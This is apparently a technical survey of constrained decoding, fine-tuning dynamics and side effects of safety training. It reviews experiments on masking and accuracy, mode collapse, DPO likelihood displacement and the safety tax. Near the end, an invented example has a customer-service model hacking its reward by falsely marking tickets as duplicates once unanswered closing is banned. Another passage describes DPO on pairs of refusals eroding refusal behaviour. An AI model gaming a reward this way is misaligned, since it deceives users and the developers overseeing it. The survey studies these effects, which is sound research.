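GUARD's happy-ending experiment used a classifier in this way, accepting a story if its last sentence scored above 0.98 for joy. One accepted story from the prompted model is about an ill uncle who can't afford health care. Nothing improves for him, and the story ends "Best of luck! Ever!" Kim and colleagues acknowledge that GUARD can produce undesirable outputs when the filter is wrong.

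A better approximation doesn't correct such errors, because the classifier defines the target. In the earlier example of a judge that missed 1% of harmful replies, 8.3% of the conditioned model's replies were harmful. If GUARD matched this target perfectly, its acceptance rate would be 100%, and 8.3% of its replies would still be harmful.

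## Experiments on task accuracy under constrained decoding

Developers mostly use token masking to get output that other software can read. Since 2024, researchers have disagreed about whether this makes models worse at the task. Some report losses of more than 20 percentage points on math problems, and others report gains. A format rule should reduce accuracy less than any other hard constraint, since it restricts only how a model writes its answer. If even format rules reduce accuracy, safety rules might reduce it more.

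### The first reports of a loss

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA-3-8B, on three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks. The reasoning tasks included GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and Last Letter, in which the model joins the last letters of several words in order. The models answered in plain language, in a format that the prompt requested but nothing enforced, and in JSON mode, a setting that guarantees valid JSON.

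On the reasoning tasks, JSON mode usually scored lowest and plain language highest. On classification, JSON mode was competitive and sometimes scored highest, and it made Gemini 1.5 Flash considerably more accurate at choosing among 49 possible diagnoses. Tam and colleagues suggest that narrowing the set of possible answers reduced errors.

But masking was probably not the main cause of the losses. In JSON mode, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning in every Last Letter reply, so it answered without working anything out. JSON allows either order. The mode also ran through OpenAI's function-calling interface, which may have changed the prompt.

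Accuracy also fell without any masking. When the prompt asked only for JSON, GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 74.7% of GSM8K problems, close to its 76.0% in plain text. When the prompt also specified the fields, the score fell to 49.3%, although nearly all the replies parsed. The newer GPT-4o mini scored 94.6% on GSM8K in plain language, 91.7% with an enforced schema, and 87.2% when only the prompt requested the format.

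### What masking can do to a correct answer

As the previous section showed, masking divides the probability of every allowed output by numbers no greater than one, so it never lowers that probability. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) apply this result to accuracy in *Constrained Decoding*. If the prompt and the reasoning stay the same and the rule allows the correct answer, masking can't make that answer less likely, and it makes the answer more likely whenever it blocks a token with nonzero probability at any step in generating it.

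The argument extends to questions with many acceptable outputs. Adding up the inequality over all the correct outputs that the rule allows gives

accuracy with the mask ≥ accuracy without it − probability of correct but forbidden outputs

If a model answers correctly 70% of the time, including 5% of the time in a forbidden form, its accuracy with the mask is at least 65%. If the grader accepts only outputs that the rule allows, masking can't reduce expected accuracy. This holds however strongly the mask intervenes. For example, if a model starts 1% of its replies with an opening brace and the mask requires one, each reply that starts that way becomes 100 times as likely, whether it is right or wrong.

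So a loss of accuracy needs some other explanation. The rule may forbid correct answers or the reasoning that leads to them, or the experiment may have changed the prompt along with the mask.

Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, can make such a loss larger. If the unmasked greedy output already satisfies the constraint, masking doesn't change it, because each of its tokens is still the most likely one. But suppose a model gives the right answer in plain text 40% of the time and in JSON 20% of the time, and a wrong answer in JSON 30% of the time and in plain text 10% of the time. A JSON mask leaves at least a 20% chance of a right answer with sampling, but with greedy decoding the model could go from always right to always wrong.

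### Separating the prompt from the mask

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) compared free-form answers, answers to a prompt that requested a format, and answers to the same prompt with masking added. They used six open-weight models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, four formats (JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX), and three tests covering competition math, graduate-level science and logic puzzles. They counted a right answer even if its format was invalid.

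| | Valid format | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form | – | 61.5% |
| Format requested in the prompt | 55.7% | 57.3% |
| Same prompt with masking | 92.2% | 55.7% |

The prompt accounts for 4.2 points of the accuracy loss and masking for 1.6. Accuracy fell by a statistically significant amount in 39 combinations of model, test and format, and in 36 of those the prompt alone caused a significant loss.

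The loss from masking is consistent with the inequality, because many of the right answers produced without masking were in an invalid format. The XML grammar also forbade the characters < and > anywhere in the reasoning, which rules out any math solution that uses them in an inequality. Of the four formats, XML had the largest average loss from masking, at 2.9 points.

Writing quality also fell when the prompt asked for LaTeX, with scores from an AI judge dropping by 5 to 16 points, depending on the model. Removing the markup before judging made little difference, so the markup alone does not explain the drop.

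The average accuracy of three recent closed models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano) rose by 1 to 3 points when the prompt requested a format. Masking for JSON did not hurt them on average either. Lee and colleagues can't tell whether this is due to training on structured output, other training or scale.

One result suggests that training affects how much accuracy a model loses under a mask. When GPT-5.4 nano had to write XML under a mask, its math accuracy fell from 88.9% to 29.5%. In the answer field it wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." An older model, GPT-5 nano, scored 86.7% in the same setting. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the newer model mainly on JSON. That could explain why the model handles JSON well, but not why the mask lowered its accuracy so much when it did well on XML without one. If most of its unmasked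 XML answers already fit the grammar, the inequality rules out masking alone as the cause.

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*. On 500 competition math problems, they found that describing a JSON format in the prompt lowered accuracy by at most 5.2 points, and that masking lowered it by another 9 to 28 points. They attribute the drop from masking to the many steps at which the mask leaves only a small share of the probability, which pushes the model away from its usual distribution.

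However, the unmasked score in this comparison counts right answers even when their JSON is invalid. Another of their comparisons, apparently with the same kind of prompt, counts only answers that are right and in valid JSON. The table combines the two.

| Model size | Plain prompt, right | JSON prompt, right | JSON prompt, right and valid | JSON prompt with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 24.6% | 20.6% | 6.4% | 6.0% |
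| 1.5B | 45.6% | 41.4% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| 3B | 54.2% | 50.3% | 30.0% | 33.4% |
| 7B | 71.4% | 71.2% | 40.4% | 43.6% |
| 8B | 39.2% | 38.0% | 27.0% | 28.6% |
| 14B | 76.0% | 70.8% | 47.0% | 47.6% |

The last two columns are nearly the same, and masking is slightly ahead for four of the six models. Almost all of the apparent loss therefore comes from correct answers that the rule forbids. One likely reason is that math answers often contain LaTeX commands such as \sqrt, and JSON does not allow a single backslash before an "s".

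The lost accuracy still matters to a user who would have accepted any right answer. But a sampler that matched the conditioned model better would not necessarily recover it, because the conditioned model can't give the lost answers in their original form either.

The other tests fit the inequality less well. On GSM8K, counting only answers that were both correct and valid, masking raised the score for five of the six models but lowered it from 91.1% to 86.4% for the largest. That drop is too large to be chance, so something other than the mask probably differed. On a test that asks for a formula instead of a number, masking lowered the score for four models. The prompt for the unmasked runs asked for the formula between START and END markers, but the grammar required double angle brackets, so the masked and unmasked runs had different allowed sets.

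### Valid outputs with the wrong contents

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, studied three models with at most 1.7 billion parameters each, small enough to run on a phone or laptop. The tasks included two-step arithmetic, Boolean logic and tracking who holds an object after several swaps. The main experiment produced 15,000 outputs in five modes. The relevant comparison is between 3,000 outputs in which only the prompt asked for JSON and 3,000 in which a mask enforced a schema with only an answer field.

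| | JSON requested in the prompt | Schema enforced by a mask |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Right answer | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Right and valid | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid but wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |

Without a mask, 7.7% of outputs had the right answer in an invalid format. The effect was clearest in arithmetic, where the models gave the correct answer 32.2% of the time without a mask, but only 3.3% of outputs were both correct and valid. With the mask, 5.3% were both correct and valid. Accuracy therefore fell by 27 points if every correct answer counts, but rose by 2 points if only those in a valid format count.

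The rest of the results are harder to explain. The average shares of answers that were both correct and valid are close only because SmolLM2's gain of about 16 points offset the two Qwen models' losses of 6.1 and 12.6 points. On object tracking, 98.7% of outputs were already valid without a mask, yet the share that was both correct and valid fell from 29.0% to 16.5% with one.

In a separate experiment, one of the Qwen models had to fill in the details of a calendar event. All 200 outputs were valid with or without the mask, but the mask reduced the share of correct events from 91.5% to 48.0%. Nearly all the errors with the mask were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

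Ray argues that small models have little capacity to spare, so the schema competes with the task. But the inequality holds for a model of any size. The mask could not have reduced accuracy this much if it allowed all 183 correct events and the prompt and settings were the same. The mask may have been narrower than the validity check, for example by fixing the order of the fields or the spacing between them. A software fault or a difference in prompts could also be responsible. Software details mattered for SmolLM2, whose accuracy under the same schema differed between two inference engines.

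Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested masking on five models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using greedy decoding throughout. The 14 tasks mostly involved extracting or formatting information. Masking made every output valid and raised content accuracy for four of the models, while the fifth already had perfect accuracy without it. The one-billion-parameter Llama improved from 77% to 99% accuracy with one of the two masking programs. Some of the gains came from simple repairs, such as writing a price as a number instead of a string.

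Masking could not supply a missing step. One task required a web search followed by an email, and the smallest model requested only the search, with or without a mask. The schema accepted a single request, so the output was valid. The one-billion-parameter Llama included the email under a mask, but the email's body was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." This output received full marks because the scoring checked only that the required fields were present.

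### Formats, valid answers and required reasoning

Whether masking helps depends on what it removes. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of constraint. A format constraint fixes only the structure, such as a JSON object with an answer field. A validity constraint also rules out answers that can't be right, such as a three-letter answer to a question about four words. A reasoning constraint restricts how the model works toward its answer.

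The experiments compared outputs with and without masking for the same prompt and expected format. On GSM8K and on Last Letter with four or eight names, combining format and validity constraints did not lower average accuracy for any of the ten models tested. This result was almost inevitable because the grading counted a right answer in the wrong format as wrong, even if it was correct JSON inside a Markdown code block. Gemma2-9B's GSM8K score rose from 0% to 86.7% with masking, mainly because only 0.2% of its unmasked JSON replies parsed.

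The gains from validity constraints are more informative. In the version of Last Letter shown below, the mask applied only to the final JSON answer, not to the reasoning before it.

| Model | No mask | Format constraint | Format and validity constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 53.6% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemma2-9B | 42.5% | 42.6% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87.6% | 87.6% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.9% | 94.7% | 95.7% |

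The format constraint made almost no difference because these models already followed the format. The validity constraint required exactly four letters, which corrected many slips. In one reply, the reasoning listed the letters o, y, a and a, but the final answer was "oya", which the constraint changed to "oyaa". Like the proof checker discussed earlier, this rule contains true information about the answer.

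Reasoning constraints gave mixed results. Forcing replies to start with "Let's think step by step" usually improved math scores, but lowered one model's score by 6.6 points on problems from the 2026 AIME, a math competition for high-school students. The inequality doesn't rule out such a drop, because the constraint forbids every correct solution that starts another way.

### Reasoning freely before constraining

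Even with masking, accuracy can depend heavily on where the model reasons. In the same Last Letter experiments, Llama3-8B scored 2.0% when it had to reason inside a JSON field and 71.0% when it reasoned in ordinary text first. The difference was much smaller for Qwen3.5-9B, which scored 88.9% and 92.8%, respectively.

Reddy and colleagues give a small example in which a model must solve 3(2x − 1) = 81, using a schema that has room for the answer but not for the working that would lead to it. With masking, the model answered 27, which is the intermediate value of 2x − 1, instead of the correct value of x, 14.

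One proposed remedy, *draft-conditioned constrained decoding*, has two steps. The model first writes an unconstrained draft. The structured answer is then generated in a second pass under a mask, with the draft in the prompt. Across six models and four tests, this raised the average share of answers that were both correct and valid from 32.9% to 43.5%. On GSM8K, the smallest model improved from 15.2% to 39.0%. The method still helped when both approaches had the same total number of tokens, although the gains were often smaller.

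The second pass mostly copies the draft's answer. In four models, it kept a correct answer 73% to 84% of the time and fixed a wrong one at most 3.3% of the time. The 14-billion-parameter model's drafts were correct on 76.0% of the competition problems, but only 58.6% of its final answers were both correct and valid.

Lee and colleagues tested a similar two-step method and found a significant improvement in 42 of 72 comparisons and a significant loss in two. Letting the model think in a hidden scratchpad before giving a single formatted answer improved 43 and worsened 11. It didn't eliminate the loss on writing tasks, and sometimes increased it.

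Format requests may reduce accuracy partly because the model writes out less of its reasoning. Lee and colleagues found that 71% of structured answers were shorter than the free-form answers to the same questions. Right answers became wrong most often when the length changed the most, whether the answer got shorter or longer, and this pattern was nearly the same with and without masking.

### From format rules to safety rules

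The inequality applies to any rule that a mask can enforce exactly, including a safety rule. If all the good answers to a harmless chemistry question follow the rule, and so does the reasoning that leads to them, masking can't make those answers less likely. If a correct answer to a toxicologist's question names a forbidden compound, the mask blocks that answer, and a better sampling method can't restore it. Safety training changes the model's weights, so it can make allowed answers less likely as well as forbidden ones.

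A small experiment by Nguyen and colleagues comes closest to testing a content ban. Four models classified movie reviews as positive or negative, but the mask blocked those two words and allowed only ten substitutes, such as "Enjoyable" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points, and the most accurate model went from 94.6% to 85.8%. The researchers still prompted the models to answer with the blocked words, so some of the loss may come from that conflict.

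Nguyen and colleagues see this as promising for content filtering, because the models could usually express the same judgment in other words. For a safety rule, such rewording would often be a failure. Banning the name of a nerve agent does little good if the model gives its formula instead. Unlike a format rule, a rule about meaning has to forbid every wording of the dangerous answer.

The inequality also holds for an output only if the mask allows every prefix of it. Unlike a parser, a safety classifier may block a harmless explanation partway through. The loss then depends on what the classifier blocks, which may be much more than the rule was meant to forbid.

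Letting a model reason freely before the constraint applies is also riskier when the constraint is for safety. A draft of a math solution is harmless, but a draft of an answer about nerve agents may contain the recipe itself, so a developer would have to hide it from the user. A dangerous draft could also make a dangerous final answer more likely, leaving more for the mask to block, whereas drafting a math solution makes a valid JSON answer more likely.

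## Where fine-tuning sends the probability it removes

Fine-tuning can make an allowed output less likely, which masking never does. Exact conditioning divides the removed probability among all allowed outputs in proportion to their previous probabilities, but gradient training has no step that does this. Training repeatedly samples some outputs and changes the weights to make the good ones more likely or the bad ones less likely. Because every output depends on the same weights, each change also affects outputs that weren't sampled. The removed probability may therefore end up on a few allowed outputs, or even on replies that the training was supposed to discourage.

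### How a model settles on one answer

Suppose a prompt has two correct answers, the model gives each a 50% probability, and training rewards every correct answer equally. Each update then raises the probability of the answer just sampled. The updates cancel out on average, but chance soon favors one answer, and training does nothing to restore the 50% split. Once an answer becomes rare, it is seldom sampled, so the model has few chances to relearn it.

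Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, prove a version of this for models that learn to find paths through a network of points. The reward is 1 for a valid path and 0 otherwise. Once the model stops making mistakes, each further update on average leaves its KL divergence from a uniform distribution over the valid next steps the same or larger. In an experiment with a one-layer model and 100 points, training accuracy reached 100% while the number of different valid paths in 100 samples kept falling. Eventually the model produced only one path for each pair of points, and further training made it worse on pairs it had not seen.

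Some methods avoid part of this drift. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common way to train reasoning models, samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so it changes nothing when every answer is correct. But training on prompts that the model still sometimes gets wrong can also narrow the range of its answers.

### Why a narrow model can beat a broad one

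Even when chance plays no role, a small KL penalty can favor a narrow model. Dymetman shows this with an example of five outputs, only the first three of which are valid. The table gives the total variation distances for his four candidates and scores each by the usual objective, which is the share of probability on valid outputs minus β times the KL divergence from the base model (in nats).

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Allowed share | Distance from conditioned model | Score at β = 0.1 | Score at β = 0.01 |
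|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioned | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 1 | 0 | 0.931 | 0.993 |
| Broad | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.886 | 0.926 |
| Narrow | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.858 | 0.968 |
| Output 1 only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.770 | 0.977 |

The conditioned model has the highest score in both columns, but if the network can't represent it, only the other three are available. At β = 0.1, the broad candidate beats the narrow one. Below a β of about 0.064 the order reverses, because an extra point of compliance adds the same amount to the score at any β, while the penalty for distorting the ratios shrinks as β falls. At β = 0.01, even the model that always gives output 1 beats the broad one. A developer who wants violations to be rare has to choose a small β, and narrow models score well when β is small.

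Narrow models are also easier for a network to learn than the conditioned model. A network can memorize one output by making each token almost certain after the previous ones. Matching the conditioned model requires getting the probabilities right at every branching point, and for some rules no efficient model can do this. Dymetman describes the resulting collapse as a qualitative prediction, not a formal guarantee.

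He tested the prediction on sequences of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is valid if its first and last digits match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are valid, as is about 35% of the base model's output. The trained model chooses each digit based only on the one before it, so it has no direct access to the first digit when it chooses the third. It can still produce a valid sequence by repeating the same digit three times.

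At β = 0.2, the trained model put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on 000 alone. It had almost stopped producing the six valid sequences that don't repeat one digit, which make up about 49% of the conditioned model's output. As β fell further, the trained model's total variation distance from the conditioned model settled near 0.67, although a model with the same limitation can get within about 0.37. Eight randomly generated base models showed the same pattern.

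The broader models aren't better for every purpose. Among models with the same limitation, the one with the lowest forward KL divergence produced valid outputs only 39% of the time, barely more often than the base model. If the rule concerned safety, the collapsed model would be the better choice.

Collapse depends partly on the path that training takes, as well as on the network's limits. Dymetman also trained a model that took both earlier digits as input, and so could match the target exactly. At small β, it still collapsed when training started from the base model, but the collapse was much milder when training started from a model already trained at a moderate β.

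### Choosing which errors to penalize

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, train toward the conditioned model directly and vary how they measure the error. They use the *alpha-divergences*, a family that runs from forward KL (as α approaches 0) to reverse KL (as α approaches 1). With g for the conditioned model and α between 0 and 1,

D_α(q, g) = (1 − Σ q(y)^α · g(y)^(1−α)) / (α(1 − α))

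If m is the allowed share of the trained model q, and q′ is q after filtering, this splits into the same two penalties as forward KL, one for forbidden outputs and one for changed ratios among allowed ones:

D_α(q, g) = (1 − m^α) / (α(1 − α)) + m^α · D_α(q′, g)

As α approaches 1, the first penalty grows without limit, so compliance outweighs everything else. In one example from the paper, a rule forbids the second of three outputs, and the target gives the other two 50% each. A model with probabilities of 0.33, 0.34 and 0.33 has a lower forward KL divergence than one with 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 (0.42 against 0.57). At α = 0.9, the second model does much better, with 1.33 against 3.47 for the first.

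In training, α controls how much extra reward a correct answer gets when the model produces it less often than the target rate. Before the method subtracts a constant, the reward for a correct answer is (g/q)^(1−α), where g is the answer's target rate and q is the model's actual rate. Suppose the model writes one correct proof at a tenth of its target rate and another at exactly its target rate. The reward for the first proof is ten times as large as for the second at α = 0, about three times as large at α = 0.5, and practically the same at α = 0.999.

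The experiments used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, so the yes-or-no rule was exact. Kruszewski and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 problems and tested it on 200 others, with 256 attempts at each. The table shows the share of attempts that were correct (pass@1) and the share of problems solved at least once (pass@256).

| Training method | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
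|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO, strong KL penalty (β = 0.1) | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| GRPO, extra reward for unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% |
| GRPO, rewarding pass@k | 55.9% | 87.5% |
| ReMax | 69.5% | 84.5% |
| RLOO | 70.5% | 81.5% |
| GPG | 71.8% | 81.0% |
| Alpha-divergence, α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α = 0.5 | 62.8% | 86.5% |
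| α = 0.75 | 64.8% | 86.5% |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| α = 0.96 | 69.6% | 86.0% |
| α = 0.99 | 70.6% | 82.5% |
| α = 0.997 | 72.2% | 83.5% |
| α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

ReMax, RLOO and GPG are reinforcement learning methods like GRPO, run here without a KL penalty. Ordinary GRPO raised single-attempt accuracy by almost 15 points, but the base model caught up once each model had 16 attempts. The GRPO-trained model solved 162 problems, compared with 173 for the base model. On one problem the researchers examined, the GRPO-trained model wrote the same proof 16 times.

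The alpha-divergence results show a trade-off between accuracy and coverage. The best coverage, at α = 0.25, is only four problems above the base model's, so that gain is much less certain than GRPO's loss of coverage. The setting α = 0.96 matched GRPO's accuracy and kept nearly all of the base model's coverage, but its neighbors at 0.95 and 0.97 covered 84.5% and 81.5%, so some of its advantage is probably noise. All of this comes from one base model and one task.

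Kruszewski and colleagues' method produces more variety but follows the checker less strictly. They acknowledge that this could be a concern when the aim is to align a model's behavior, as it is with a safety rule. They suggest also checking outputs at run time, as GUARD does.

### How far a KL penalty protects variety

In the Lean experiments, the strong KL penalty preserved coverage but removed most of the accuracy gain. Wang and colleagues found the same trade-off in path-finding, where a heavier penalty left a larger number of distinct paths but lowered training accuracy. They show that the penalty helps if the base model is reasonably good. But if the base model gives a valid step very little probability, the penalty stops training from raising that probability much.

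It is less clear that the penalty works by leading training to the balanced optimum described earlier. At β = 0.1, that optimum multiplies the odds of a correct proof by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the success rate on a problem that the base model solves 1% of the time would rise above 99%. The trained model averaged only 60.7%, so training stopped far short of the optimum unless the software applied the penalty more heavily than the formula implies. The penalty may have preserved variety mainly by slowing training.

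Two papers from 2026 argue that a KL penalty is not enough. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) group a model's solutions into strategies, which are sets of solutions that training tends to reinforce or suppress together. They prove that if the reward gap between the best and second-best strategies is large enough relative to the penalty's weight β, the optimal policy puts nearly all probability on the best one.

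This is compatible with the result that a yes-or-no reward preserves the ratios among correct answers, because the two results describe different choices. Suppose a model uses algebra and geometry equally often, and they succeed 90% and 70% of the time. Exact conditioning keeps only the successful attempts, so algebra's share rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7), or 56%. But if training can change how often the model uses each method and not how often each method succeeds, the optimum depends on their average rewards, 0.9 and 0.7. At β = 0.1, the optimal ratio of algebra to geometry is e², or about 7.4 to 1. At β = 0.02, it is about 22,000 to 1, so geometry nearly disappears even though most geometry solutions are correct.

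In their experiments, GRPO and several variants, including one with a KL penalty, improved for a while and then abruptly lost accuracy. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, GRPO scored 43.3% on the 2026 AIME with or without the KL penalty, and the researchers' method scored 56.7%. Their method suggests four different approaches to each training problem and penalizes any approach whose probability grows much faster than the others'. Adding only the four suggestions to the other training methods made little difference. The sudden loss of accuracy is a more severe failure than the loss of coverage in the Lean experiments, and loss of variety may not be its only cause.

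Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, argue that the penalty keeps a model near its starting point but doesn't stop it from settling on one of several high-reward answers. Their derivation treats the target as a single best answer, which leaves out the penalty's effect on the target, so their argument is stronger for weak penalties than for strong ones. Their remedy is to compare the answers in each sampled group and train the model to give them probabilities that match their rewards.

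They tested it on puzzles such as finding a short route through a set of cities, where many answers are valid but few are close to the best. On a version with pictures, the share of valid answers rose from 55.7% with GRPO to 61.9%, and average quality relative to a reference solution rose from 38.4% to 43.1%. The matching term without GRPO barely improved quality (38.5%). The rewards were graded, so even the optimum would favor some valid answers over others. The scores also measure the quality of answers, not their variety.

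Some loss of variety is harmless, as when a model answers every request for a nerve agent recipe with the same refusal. The Lean results matter for safety because the same kind of training could also narrow the answers to harmless questions.

### When pushing one reply down raises another

Many developers train models on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) adjusts the weights to widen the gap between the two replies' log-probabilities. The gap can widen even when both probabilities fall. If the preferred reply drops from 10% to 5% and the rejected one from 10% to 0.5%, the ratio of preferred to rejected rises from 1 to 10, but 14.5 percentage points of probability move to other replies. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call a fall in the preferred reply's probability *likelihood displacement*.

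Small models were trained to say whether they agreed with a statement, using one prompt at a time and one-token answers. The table shows how far the probability of the preferred answer fell at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Probability of preferred answer | Answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
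| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "No", but also "Yes" and "Yeah" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No", but also "Yes" |

When the two answers were opposites, the probability went to harmless variants of the preferred one, but when they were similar, some of it went to answers with the opposite meaning.

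This happens because of how the model scores tokens. It turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called the hidden embedding, and each token has its own list, called its unembedding. The model scores a token by multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. To favor "No" over "Never", training moves the hidden embedding in the direction of No's unembedding minus Never's. The subtraction cancels much of what the two words have in common, including their negative meaning. Any token whose unembedding points in the remaining direction gets a higher score.

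Suppose only one direction matters, and "Yes" is at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. The position of "No" minus that of "Never" is +1, so training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden embedding toward "Yes". If the probabilities of "No", "Never" and "Yes" start at 80%, 15% and 5%, a move of two units changes them to 22.5%, 0.6% and 76.9%. "No" is now 39 times as likely as "Never", up from about 5 times, as intended, but the model now usually outputs "Yes".

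For longer replies, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the hidden embeddings at every token. The score is H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺, where H⁺ and H⁻ are the sums of these embeddings over the preferred and rejected replies. Training on the pairs with the highest scores lowered the preferred replies' probabilities most, while training on the pairs with the lowest scores raised them. The number of edits needed to turn one reply into the other did not predict the effect.

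The same shift in probability can undo safety training. Researchers generated two replies to each prompt from two models that already refused most unsafe requests. They labeled refusals as preferred and trained the models with DPO. Since the models usually refused, both replies were refusals in more than 70% of the pairs. After training, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. It fell by similar amounts on prompts not used in training.

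Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% also worked. Adding a term that directly raises the preferred reply's probability also stopped the drop, but increased refusals less. Training on human-labeled replies from a varied set of other models caused no displacement. Training only on pairs of non-refusals also reduced refusal rates, so the problem isn't limited to pairs of refusals. SafeDPO drops pairs of unsafe replies but keeps pairs of safe ones, so it may still be vulnerable.

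Ren and Sutherland (2024) offer a different account, the *squeezing effect*. When a gradient step pushes one reply down, softmax raises the score of every other reply in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely of them gains the most. The table shows this for four replies with separate scores, after one step of size 1 against reply D.

| Reply | Before | After pushing D down | After conditioning on "not D" |
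|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 68.3% | 60.6% |
| B | 30% | 25.3% | 30.3% |
| C | 9% | 6.2% | 9.1% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 0% |

The step takes less than one percentage point from D, but A gains more than eight, mostly from B and C. Conditioning would have raised A, B and C slightly.

Razin and colleagues place Ren and Sutherland's work among analyses of simpler settings, such as linear models or replies that differ by one token. Squeezing has trouble explaining the one-token results that Razin and colleagues report. The preferred answer usually started out by far the most likely, so squeezing should have raised its probability. And when both replies are single tokens after the same prompt, raising one and lowering the other have opposite effects on the scores of all other tokens, so the effects cancel. In longer replies, the two changes occur after different text, so squeezing can still contribute.

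In safety training, if a model's most likely reply is a refusal, squeezing would strengthen that refusal, whereas displacement between two similar refusals can weaken it.

### The nearest permitted strategy

An older argument in AI safety holds that if a developer forbids the best strategy for reaching a goal, a system that searches hard will take the best one still permitted, which may be almost the same. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, called this the *nearest unblocked strategy*. Each new ban leads to another slight variation, unless the developer can describe what is wrong with all of the variations.

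In an invented example, a customer service model earns a reward of 0.6 for solving a problem, 1.0 for closing the ticket unanswered, and 0.95 for falsely marking it as a duplicate. The developer notices the unanswered tickets and forbids closing tickets unanswered, but doesn't think to forbid false duplicate markings. The table compares the base model with the optimum of training at β = 0.02, with and without the rule.

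| | Base model | Base model with rule | Trained model | Trained model with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | 98.9% | 99.9% | under 0.001% | 0.002% |
| Close unanswered | 1% | 0 | 99.2% | 0 |
| Mark as duplicate | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 99.998% |

Conditioning the base model barely changes how often it marks tickets as duplicates, because conditioning multiplies the probability of every allowed output by the same factor, here about 1.01. The base model also has no goal that would make one bad behavior a substitute for another. After strong training, the same rule moves almost all of the removed probability to false duplicates, because they receive nearly as much reward as the forbidden behavior.

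The argument therefore holds only if the optimization is strong and the rule is incomplete. At β = 1, the trained model with the rule would still solve the problem 99.9% of the time. If the rule also covered false duplicates, solving the problem would be the only option left, however strong the training.

In this example, applying the rule during training and filtering the trained model afterward both give the last column. Filtering is safe for the base model because the rule excludes only 1% of its outputs. In the trained model, the rule excludes 99.2%, so each remaining output becomes more than 120 times as likely. Filtering a heavily optimized model can therefore produce the nearest permitted strategy, even though filtering involves no optimization.

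## Reasoning and general ability before and after safety training

A rule against harmful answers excludes almost no answers to an algebra problem, so exact conditioning on that rule would leave a model's algebra almost unchanged. Safety training can also affect algebra, because it changes weights the model uses for both harmful requests and algebra problems. Researchers measure these side effects by testing a model on math, science and coding before and after the training. Across experiments, the loss ranges from nothing measurable to more than half of the model's accuracy.

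### A large loss from a thousand refusals

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. Learning to reason this way had made the model better at math and science, but also far more willing to answer harmful questions. They fine-tuned all its weights on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe replies, going through the set five times.

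They tried two datasets, DirectRefusal and SafeChain. Every reply in DirectRefusal is a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a refusal. SafeChain's replies come from a larger DeepSeek model and contain long reasoning about the request. The table gives accuracy on math competition problems (AIME and MATH500) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). It also gives the share of 1,000 harmful test questions for which an automated judge rated the answer harmful.

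| | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

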